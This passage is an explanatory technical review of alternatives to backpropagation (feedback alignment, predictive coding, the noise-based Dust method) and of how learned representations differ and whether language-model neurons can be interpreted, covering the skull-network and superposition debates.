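The gap did not clearly widen with depth in the benchmark's image experiments. It was about 31, 33 and 32 points in convolutional networks with three, six and nine layers. In a separate experiment, forward-forward reached 73.7 per cent on a three-layer network, compared with 48.0 in the benchmark, so training details matter a great deal. Some local methods did far better. AugLocal, which gives each layer an auxiliary network about as deep as the layers above it, reached 86.7 per cent with nine layers, against 86.1 for backpropagation. Its early layers still get their credit through many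 other layers, but those layers are not part of the finished network.

In Wu and colleagues' language models, the gap between backpropagation and training layers separately widened with model size. As the models grew from 2 layers and 7 million weights to 12 layers and 124 million, perplexity fell from 138 to 28 with backpropagation but only from 516 to 258 with forward-forward. With layer-wise training on a next-token loss, perplexity fell from 166 to 42, going from 1.2 to 1.5 times the backpropagation figure.

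Moon and colleagues found that with four blocks, the gap instead shrank slightly in the larger model. This is probably because Wu and colleagues isolated every layer, so their larger models had more cuts, while Moon and colleagues kept four blocks throughout. A perplexity ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a loss gap of 0.41, about three times the gap that Moon and colleagues found with four blocks and simple auxiliary networks in a model of almost the same size.

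### Whether the two 2026 results conflict

Mansur and Zylberberg report that layer-wise training can match end-to-end training, while Wu and colleagues found that it falls far behind. These results are compatible because Mansur and Zylberberg also found a deficit at ordinary widths, and the network used by Wu and colleagues never has more than 256 channels. That network also has 12 layers, three times as many as the one in which layer-wise training outperformed end-to-end training.

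The local losses differ even more. Goodness is a single number per layer, and a layer can raise it by strengthening one pattern of activity. Barlow Twins requires 256 numbers that don't repeat each other, which directly counters the collapse Wu and colleagues describe.

Freezing each layer before training the next also stops the next layer's inputs from shifting, but this is unlikely to be the decisive difference. When Sakamoto and Sato trained ResNet18 this way, accuracy fell from 89.3 to 86.6 per cent.

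The choice of baseline also matters. Mansur and Zylberberg's layer-wise networks rival a shallow network trained without labels, at about 78 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Wu and colleagues' ResNets reached 95 per cent when trained with labels and backpropagation. Neither study trained a very wide forward-forward network, which would test whether width helps only when the local loss rewards varied features.

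Layer-wise and end-to-end training can also reach similar accuracy with differently organised features. At 16× width, Mansur and Zylberberg's two four-layer networks were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the layer-wise one had larger differences between classes relative to the variation within each class. At 32×, it also spread the differences between classes more evenly over independent directions. Both properties should make classification easier, and both exceeded the highest values the end-to-end network reached during training.

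These statistics summarise each network separately, so they don't measure how closely the two networks match in which images they represent as similar. CKA or neighbour overlap would measure this. *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* (2024) compared networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, and found low CKA between the layers of one trained by backpropagation through time and those of one trained with local losses. But the two networks also differed in accuracy, so the low similarity may partly reflect that one had learned the task less well. Comparing Mansur and Zylberberg's 16× networks, which are nearly equal in accuracy, would be a cleaner test.

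## Whether other learning procedures produce other representations

Layer-wise training and forward-forward do not use a network-wide error signal. Other procedures use one but compute it without the usual backward pass. Many of these began as attempts to explain how a brain could learn, and one group has recently trained small language models.

### Objections from biology

Backpropagation uses the same weight to carry activity forward and the error signal backward. A synapse passes signals mainly in one direction, so a brain using backpropagation would need a second connection to carry the error back. It would also need some way to keep the two connections equally strong as they change, a difficulty known as the weight transport problem.

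The two passes also have to run one after the other. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) lists this separation as an objection, along with weight transport and the reliance on a global error. According to *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024), many proposed alternatives still assume an exact pairing between units in the forward and feedback paths.

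### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2016, drops the requirement that the two sets of weights match. It replaces the transposed weights in the backward recursion with a matrix B of random numbers that never change:

δ = f′(x) ∘ Bδ⁺

It is surprising that feedback alignment works at all, but the chain of three weights shows how it can. Suppose the weights start at 0.5, 2 and −1, the input is 1, the target is 3, and both feedback weights are 1. The output is −1, so the error signal at the output is −4. Backpropagation would multiply this signal by w₃ = −1 on the way down and correctly lower w₁. Feedback alignment multiplies it by 1 instead and raises w₁, and a step of size 0.1 increases the loss from 8 to 8.8.

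The last weight is next to the output, so its update needs no feedback weight and is correct. It rises from −1 to −0.6, then to 0.23 after a second step. Now it has the same sign as its feedback weight, the signals to the earlier layers point in the right direction, and the loss is down to 2.5. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026) describes the general effect, in which learning brings the forward weights into line with the feedback weights and the error signal comes to approximate the gradient.

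With infinitely small steps, feedback alignment takes this chain to weights of about 1.33, 2.76 and 0.82. Gradient flow from the same start ends at −1.02, 2.19 and −1.34. Both networks triple their input, but for an input of 1, the first hidden unit has an activity of 1.33 under feedback alignment and −1.02 under gradient flow. The architecture, data, loss and starting weights are the same, so a credit rule can change a representation by itself. This example doesn't show whether it changes anything important in a large network.

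Alignment is harder to achieve in larger networks. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through a separate random matrix, so all layers can update in parallel. According to *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, this method fails on deep convolutional networks and performs poorly on transformers.

The Kolen–Pollack method trains the feedback weights as well as the forward weights. It applies the same update to each forward weight and its feedback partner, and shrinks both slightly at every step. Because the updates are equal, only the shrinking changes the difference between the two weights. If each step shrinks the weights by 1 per cent, the difference halves every 69 steps. The feedback signal therefore approaches the true gradient without any weights being copied.

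### Predictive coding

Predictive coding replaces the backward pass with a period of settling. In one common form, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network keeps track of how far each unit's activity is from the prediction. For the chain, let r₁ and r₂ be the activities of the hidden units, and hold the output at the target *d*. The prediction errors are

ε₁ = r₁ − w₁

ε₂ = r₂ − w₂r₁

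ε₃ = d − w₃r₂

The weights stay still while r₁ and r₂ move to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Then each weight changes in proportion to the error at its upper end times the activity at its lower end. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to r₁ and r₂ are zero, which gives

ε₂ = w₃ε₃

ε₁ = w₂ε₂

When a linear predictive coding network settles with its output fixed at the target, each hidden unit's error equals the next unit's error multiplied by the weight between them. Backpropagation uses the same recursion, but its error signals have the opposite sign. For example, in a chain with weights of 0.5, 2 and 1, an input of 1 and a target of 3, the predictive coding errors settle at 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Backpropagation's error signals are −4, −2 and −2, which are in the same proportions.

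Predictive coding changes the weights in different proportions from backpropagation because settling has moved the activities. r₁ has gone from 0.5 to 1.17 and r₂ from 1 to 2.67, so the three weights change in the ratio 4 : 2.3 : 5.3, where backpropagation gives 4 : 1 : 2. If the target is 1.06, much closer to the current output of 1, the activities hardly move and the ratio is 4 : 1.04 : 2.1. So predictive coding approximates the gradient well when the error is small. Leutenegger cites a 2017 result by Whittington and Bogacz that it approximates backpropagation under certain conditions.

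Each weight change now uses only quantities at the two ends of the connection. But settling still sends ε₃ down through w₃, so this form of predictive coding does not eliminate weight transport.

### Learning from noise

Another way to estimate a unit's error signal is to nudge the unit and measure the change in the loss. In the chain with w₃ = 1, adding 0.01 to the second hidden unit's total lowers the loss from 2 to 1.98005. Dividing the change by the nudge gives −1.995, close to the true error signal of −2.

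Activity perturbation, also known as node perturbation, nudges many units at once. It adds σaⱼ to the total of each unit *j*, where σ is small and the aⱼ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The loss then changes by approximately

ΔE ≈ σ Σₖ δₖ aₖ

Multiplying both sides by aⱼ/σ and averaging over many trials removes every term except the one for unit *j*, because the noise at different units is independent:

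average of (aⱼ ΔE / σ) ≈ δⱼ

Multiplying by the activity of the layer below gives the weight gradient, as before. No signal has to travel backward, and the units don't need to be differentiable.

Perturbing units gives a noisy estimate of the signal. With normally distributed noise, *n* units and N trials, the expected squared error is (n + 1)/N times the squared length of the true signal. For a layer of 1,000 units, the error after 1,000 trials is about as large as the signal itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the signal's length takes about 100,000 trials. Perturbing the layer's million incoming weights instead would take about a thousand times as many trials for the same relative accuracy.

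*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) separates learning rules that aim to recover the true gradient, such as predictive coding and Kolen–Pollack, from those that don't, such as feedback alignment and activity perturbation. Grouping the last two together seems a little misleading. Perturbation's average estimate approaches the gradient as the noise level σ shrinks, and its errors are mostly random, whereas feedback alignment can point consistently in the wrong direction until the weights have aligned.

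Noise can also reveal the weights themselves. If independent noise makes the lower units fluctuate, the covariance between the output of unit *i* and the total input to unit *j*, divided by the variance of unit *i*'s output, equals wⱼᵢ. A network can estimate its feedback weights from these fluctuations and run the usual recursion with the estimates. Ikemoto did this in networks with up to four hidden layers, whose units need noise to fire. Their accuracy on a subset of handwritten digits was within two percentage points of backpropagation's.

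### Dust

In October 2026 Q Labs, a small research lab, applied activity perturbation to language models. *Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes the lab's method as the first of its kind to compete with backpropagation at pretraining transformers. The main idea is to add independent noise at every token, so that one forward pass over thousands of tokens tests thousands of perturbations at once, without making altered copies of the weights.

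Leaving aside some special cases, one update works as follows:

1. The program runs the model and records the loss at every token.
2. It adds noise to the outputs of one type of layer, with a fresh random draw for each token, and measures how much the loss at each token improves.
3. It gives each token's noise a reward, which adds up the improvement at that token and, with a discount γ, the improvements at later tokens.
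4. It repeats this with new noise and averages the draws, weighted by their rewards, to estimate the error signal at each token.
5. It multiplies the estimate by the layer's input to get a weight gradient, and hands that to an ordinary optimiser.

The discount in the third step matters because noise at one token can change the predictions at many later ones. The losses on those predictions also depend on noise added elsewhere, so counting them in full increases the variance of the estimate. Discounting them omits part of the true gradient, and drawing more samples does not correct this bias. With γ = 0, noise in a feed-forward layer would get credit only for its effect on its own token's prediction, as in myopic training.

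Dust handles attention differently. 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, explains that Dust scores noise in the queries, keys and values by combining the noise's effect on the attention output with the error signal already estimated there. This reintroduces one step of the chain rule, using noise in place of the derivative.

The models had between 2 million and 243 million weights and learned from at most 20 million tokens of web text. Fu and colleagues' comparison of number representations used 500 times as many tokens. Dust performed better with 64 noise draws than EGGROLL, a method that perturbs weights, did with a population of 16,384. Dahal and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient at a million tokens or more. They also found that the 243-million-weight model beat one 120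 times smaller at most population sizes. This is unexpected under the variance formula, because the larger model has more units to perturb.

Dust's gradient estimates point in directions more similar to backpropagation's gradients as the population grows, and this agreement holds at every scale tested, up to a billion tokens. This suggests that training with a large enough population should produce much the same features as backpropagation. But matching on average doesn't guarantee this, because gradient noise can move weights between solutions with equal loss, and Dust adds a good deal of noise.

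Dust's performance relative to backpropagation depends mostly on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent and one pass through the data, it matches backpropagation, and Dahal and colleagues report several settings in which it does better. 机器之心 points out that some of these wins come from fitted curves, not completed runs. It also describes an outside replication by SOTAAZ Lab, which largely reproduced the results but found only a small gap between the methods. Backpropagation did clearly better, with far less compute, once it had a better optimiser or several passes through the data. Dahal and colleagues say Dust would have to use several orders of magnitude less compute before it could replace backpropagation.

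Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), a public contest for training without a backward pass, gives a direct comparison with backpropagation. Using a model with 37.7 million weights and 10 million training tokens, Dust with the AdamW optimiser reached a loss of 4.167 in 1.76 hours, while backpropagation with Adam reached 3.769.

Contestants then cut the time to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds in ten days, partly by dividing the work among several processors. They also lowered the best loss to 3.676, which is better than backpropagation with Adam but still worse than backpropagation with the winning entry's optimiser. One contribution estimates the error signal only at the top layer and gives every block below the same copy. In a residual network, this copy is the part of the error signal that travels along the identity path, without the parts that travel along longer paths. Surprisingly,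 this crude signal helps. Q Labs warn that most of the records are refinements tuned to this one setting, and expect larger scales to need more fundamental changes.

### Learning machinery that assembles itself

Feedback alignment, predictive coding and Dust all start from machinery that somebody designed. Liao and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026) ask how such machinery could arise in a brain. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) quotes Liao on the reason: "The brain has to organize itself."

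Their network has an ascending stream that computes the answer and a descending stream that carries an error signal back from the output. Four sets of connections join each pair of neighbouring layers: one within each stream, and one in each direction between the streams. All four begin with random strengths and learn by the same kind of rule, in which the change at a synapse depends on its own activity and on that of other synapses on the same neuron. The streams can have different numbers of units. Making the cross-connections one-to-one and freezing them gives the Kolen–Pollack method.

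Liao and colleagues prove that, up to an error they can measure, such networks come to follow

Δθ = −ηMg

where θ is the list of weights, g is the gradient, η sets the step size and M is a matrix that emerges from learning. Over time M becomes positive semidefinite, which means that gᵀMg is never negative. A small enough step therefore doesn't raise the loss. It can still go in quite another direction than backpropagation's. If the gradient is (3, 1) and M multiplies the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 1, the step is proportional to (0.3, 1), and mostly changes the second weight. When many settings of the weights have the same loss, steps of this kind can end at a different one.

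The network's reported performance is on a par with backpropagation's, including on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It still needs the ascending and descending streams from the outset, a module that computes the error at the output, and cross-connections that adjust activity without driving it. It does away with weight transport and the fixed pairing of units, but keeps separate phases, running the ascending stream first and then the descending one.

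### Comparisons with brain scans

If different learning rules produce different representations, some may resemble the brain's more than others. Leutenegger tested this with four rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens or weakens a connection depending on which of its two units fires first. He used each rule to train the same small convolutional network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images.

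Leutenegger then showed the networks 720 photographs of objects that three people had seen in a brain scanner. For each network layer and each brain area, a table lists how much the responses to the two images in each pair differ. The match between a layer and a brain area is the rank correlation between their tables, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both tables rank the pairs in the same order.

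An August 2026 correction to *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) withdrew the finding that backpropagation damaged the match with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, far more than predictive coding and STDP did. That finding had looked like good evidence that a global error signal reshapes early layers more than local rules do.

The cause was a software defect. After training, batch normalisation should switch from the current batch's statistics to stored ones, but in the predictive-coding and STDP networks it never did. These networks therefore rescaled each batch of test images using that batch's own statistics, which hid the drift the study was meant to measure. The table shows how the V1 match changed over training when the same layer is compared throughout.

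| Learning rule | With the defect | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| Predictive coding | +0.001 | −0.040 |
| STDP | +0.004 | −0.018 |

Predictive coding now loses more of the match than backpropagation does. We can conclude little about predictive coding in general from this, because in this implementation the first layer's weights moved by only about 2 per cent and the third layer's did not move at all. The drifting normalisation statistics may account for most of the change.

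Even the general decline is in doubt. The networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide but tested on photographs 224 pixels wide. When Leutenegger tested at 32 pixels, the backpropagation network's match to V1 returned to its starting value. In a later reanalysis that put the units' activities on a common scale, the trained network matched V1 slightly better than the untrained one, by 0.011.

The companion paper, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, has the same weakness. Leutenegger re-ran its experiment with the defect repaired, and at 224 pixels the untrained network had a V1 match of 0.053, against 0.022 for backpropagation. The untrained network's advantage also disappears at 32 pixels and reverses with the common scale. Even 0.053 is a weak match, since image brightness alone gives 0.054.

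In an object-responsive area further along the visual pathway, the networks trained by backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP all matched the brain better than the untrained one. No two trained networks differed statistically significantly, but the data from this area are noisy enough that a real difference could have gone undetected.

The networks also differed in more than their credit rule. In a test of one network per rule, backpropagation classified 75.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, STDP 57.4, predictive coding 56.7 and feedback alignment 38.8. The predictive-coding and STDP networks used backpropagation for their final layers, and feedback alignment used a different optimiser and larger starting weights. Feedback alignment had the lowest V1 match of all, 0.009, but any of these differences could be the reason.

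### Two networks that draw the same skull

A cleaner comparison would use networks that behave identically. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found such a pair among networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every position draws the whole picture, and plotting a hidden unit's activity at every position shows exactly what that unit computes.

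The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then made altered offspring by changing weights, adding units and connections, and choosing new activation functions. Nobody set a target, so a visitor who was breeding an egg and got something like a teapot could carry on with the teapot. After many such choices, one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

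Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers and activation functions, starting from random weights and using stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull's colour at every pixel. The two networks produce pictures that look the same.

The networks have little in common internally. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The gradient-trained network has far more patterns, many of them fine-grained and unlike any part of a skull. None is symmetrical until the output layer.

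Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity separately in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. Its opposite is a unified factored representation.

### What a single weight changes

A one-dimensional image shows why fracture could matter. Let the brightness at position *x* be |x|, so the left half mirrors the right. One network computes |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by a weight of 1. Another uses one rectifier for the right half and one for the left, each with its own outgoing weight of 1. Both have zero loss and zero gradients, so further training would leave both unchanged.

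Raising the single weight in the first network to 1.5 brightens the whole picture evenly, while raising one of the two weights in the second brightens only one half. If both networks learn a brighter picture from examples of the right half alone, the first also gets the left half right, but the second leaves it unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on the skulls by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. They report that in the gradient-trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way and breaks its symmetry. They printed examples that show each network at its best, and also published the complete set.

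A network can mix its hidden activity in many ways without changing its output, so the gradient-trained network might have the tidy features spread over several units. To check this, Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of activity instead of single units, and also moved the weights in random directions. The gradient-trained skull still lost its structure, while the evolved one still varied sensibly. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images and with networks trained with ordinary rectifiers.

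### From the skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect. They call the trained skull network an impostor because it behaves perfectly for every possible input, so the disorder inside it can't be seen from its behaviour. A language model might likewise do well on every benchmark while computing the same idea in several unrelated ways. They argue that this would do the most harm where training data are sparse, as at the frontier of knowledge, and would also hamper creativity and further learning.

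Their evidence from language models is much thinner. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for different objects, but behaviour alone can't distinguish this from one unreliable procedure that some words disrupted. They acknowledge that such failures become less common as models grow, but reply that the skull example shows a representation can be fractured even when behaviour is perfect. That is a fair point, but it means that better behaviour can never count against the hypothesis, and only evidence from inside the models could.

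The skull is an odd case to generalise from because the networks are tiny and each one learns a single picture. The gradient-trained network also saw every pixel during training, so it gained nothing by exploiting the symmetry. A language model is trained on only a small part of what people might ask it, and reusing a procedure helps it handle the rest.

Backpropagation can also produce shared features. Hinton's family-tree network gave English and Italian counterparts nearly the same code, but it had only six units to describe a person, and weight decay kept its weights small. The skull network's training target created no comparable pressure toward a compact representation. Its random starting weights may also have caused some of the disorder, since a network can fit its data while keeping most of its initial features.

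The main problem with comparing the two skull networks is that their histories differ in almost every way. The evolved network started small and grew, and each addition had to work with what was already there. People chose its ancestors, probably favouring lines whose offspring changed in interesting and orderly ways, which is roughly what the weight test measures. Its goals also changed, whereas the trained network had one fixed target throughout. The credit assignment rule is only one of these differences, and there is no particular reason to single it out as the cause of the different representations.

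Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution would also produce fractured representations if it pursued one fixed objective, and that gradient descent might avoid them if researchers used it to seek novelty. One could test this by evolving a network towards the finished skull image, or by training one with gradient descent on each of the skull's ancestors in turn. If the gradient-trained network had an orderly representation, the fixed target would be the cause of the fracturing rather than backpropagation.

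## Whether the learned units can be understood

The skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained by gradient descent drew its picture perfectly, but its hidden units made little sense to anyone who looked at them. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs, and any internal code that produces the right outputs gets the same loss. Weight decay helped make the family-tree features tidy, but no term in the loss rewards a unit for having one recognisable meaning.

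In a purely linear layer, the individual units have no special status. Suppose one hidden unit responds to red objects and another to round ones, so a red object gives activities (1, 0) and a round object gives (0, 1). If the activity is rotated by 45 degrees and the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the network's output is the same for every input. But a red object now gives (0.71, 0.71) and a round one gives (−0.71, 0.71), so both units respond to both properties.

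Activation functions make it harder to rotate a layer without changing what it computes. A rectifier acts on each unit separately and would turn −0.71 into 0, so the rotated layer would compute something different. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such functions make individual units more likely to have a meaning, but only to some extent. The hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward branches, which researchers usually call neurons, are therefore a reasonable place to look for meaning, though they may not have any.

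### Three features in two dimensions

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. For instance, one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

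v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the products, and applies a rectifier.

| Features present | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the rectifier | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
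| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The −0.5 readings in the first row are interference. The rectifier removes them when one feature is present, but two features weaken each other and three cancel completely. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average squared error is

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a unit each and drop the third, always guessing its average value *p*. This gives an error of p(1 − p). When p = 0.05, the error is 0.004 with superposition and 0.048 with a dropped feature. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, above which superposition is worse. Overlapping directions therefore reduce the error for features that seldom occur together. They also make the units polysemantic, since the first unit responds to all three features.

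Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so a layer of 1,000 units can hold many more than 1,000 nearly independent directions. But interference grows with the number of features present at once. Ten features disturb the reading of another by about 0.1, and a thousand disturb it by about 1, which is as large as the signal.

The first clear demonstrations of superposition in a neural network came from toy models of this kind. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, knew of no earlier unambiguous case. In their small networks, features formed regular geometric arrangements, and the switch between storing a feature and dropping it could be abrupt. But the experimenters chose the features and how often each occurred, and nobody has such a list for a language model. The toy results therefore show that superposition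 can be worthwhile, but not how much real networks use it.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition either. In the rotated example with red and round objects, both units respond to both properties, but the two features lie in two dimensions and do not overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others, one where the network represents features nonlinearly and one where it composes its representations without distinct features.

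If superposition is common, labelling neurons one by one won't work. Many researchers have instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It then reconstructs the activity from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this method, applied to the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, found curve detectors that were not visible in single neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

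A tidy list of features may still not reflect what a network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

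### The argument that networks are already clean

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped assemble that evidence, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed too mixed to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which caused the later layers to overflow, and to weak tools, which made the mixture look worse. Later networks adopted changes that help deep layers learn, the best known being residual connections. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original study.

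Better tools alone can't explain the difference, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it today. If the result holds up, readability depended on the architecture, since the data and the network's size did not change. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars, while larger ones had several neurons for particular kinds of car. Under the superposition account, a small network should instead pack unrelated things together.

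Cammarata also withdraws the best-known examples. According to the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts was responding to a V shape they share. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article that Cammarata co-wrote, described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

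For most remaining cases, the essay proposes an explanation it calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to related patterns, and then to things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture of patterns if it is examined only at the end of training.

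The essay's most quoted claim is its estimate of how much of a language model can be understood. A neuron's activity in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

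The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this in a footnote, giving the example of a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether that is one job or three is a matter of judgement. Recursive generalisation makes the judgement harder, because a patient observer can link almost any two things through enough intermediate steps. A stricter test is to check the order in which a neuron's responses appear during training. If "diy" really connects "iy" to "do it yourself", the neuron should respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata says that neurons did develop this way in every case the essay's research followed.

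The findings about curve detectors also complicate the claim. InceptionV1's early layers were widely considered readable, but an autoencoder found features there that no single neuron showed. Even when every neuron in a layer has an accurate label, the layer can carry further information in combinations of neurons.

### Labels, circuits and whole networks

Reactions to the essay were sharply divided, partly because people took it to support different claims. Labelling a unit means accurately describing when it is active and what it does. Explaining a behaviour requires more than this. It requires a circuit, a set of connected units that accounts for how the model produces that behaviour. Understanding the whole network would mean being able to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried and explain why it behaves that way.

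*Media Monitor* reports three sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

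Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible, just as a mechanic could name nine in ten parts of an engine without knowing why it stalls. Potts's objection is harder to answer with the essay's evidence, which is mostly one researcher's examples and audits. Goodfire published a more systematic study three weeks later.

### Testing the labels

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward branches consist of many small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Like most recent language models, it computes a neuron's activity as the product of two numbers:

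activity = SiLU(gate) × up

A neuron's activity is SiLU(gate) × up, where "gate" and "up" are both weighted sums of the residual stream and SiLU is a smooth version of the rectifier. The neuron has two poles because its activity takes the sign of "up" when the gate is positive. With the gate at 3, for example, the activity is 5.7 if "up" is 2 and −5.7 if "up" is −2. With the gate at −3, the activity is close to zero for both values of "up".

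Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activity in each forward pass, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that far outweighed the others. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

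They also tested written descriptions, which AI agents produced by experimenting on the neurons. A judge model given the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because even a vague description would rule out most random text. In a harder test, they ablated the neuron, predicted its activity token by token from the description, and put the predicted values back. Where activity was strong, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description.

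Evidence from outside Goodfire supports the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely next word. In about 1 per cent or less of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

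Labels also have to work in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used labelled neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples.

### A smaller share but a larger number

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9 per cent, a figure that came from one model. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

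| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share of active neurons supports the view that neurons specialise, but their number matters more for explaining a prediction. Even with perfect labels, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve 286,000 active neurons.

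The original figure is also higher when all active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, but they left another, always-active expert intact. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. When all the neurons are ranked together, the required share falls to 12 per cent.

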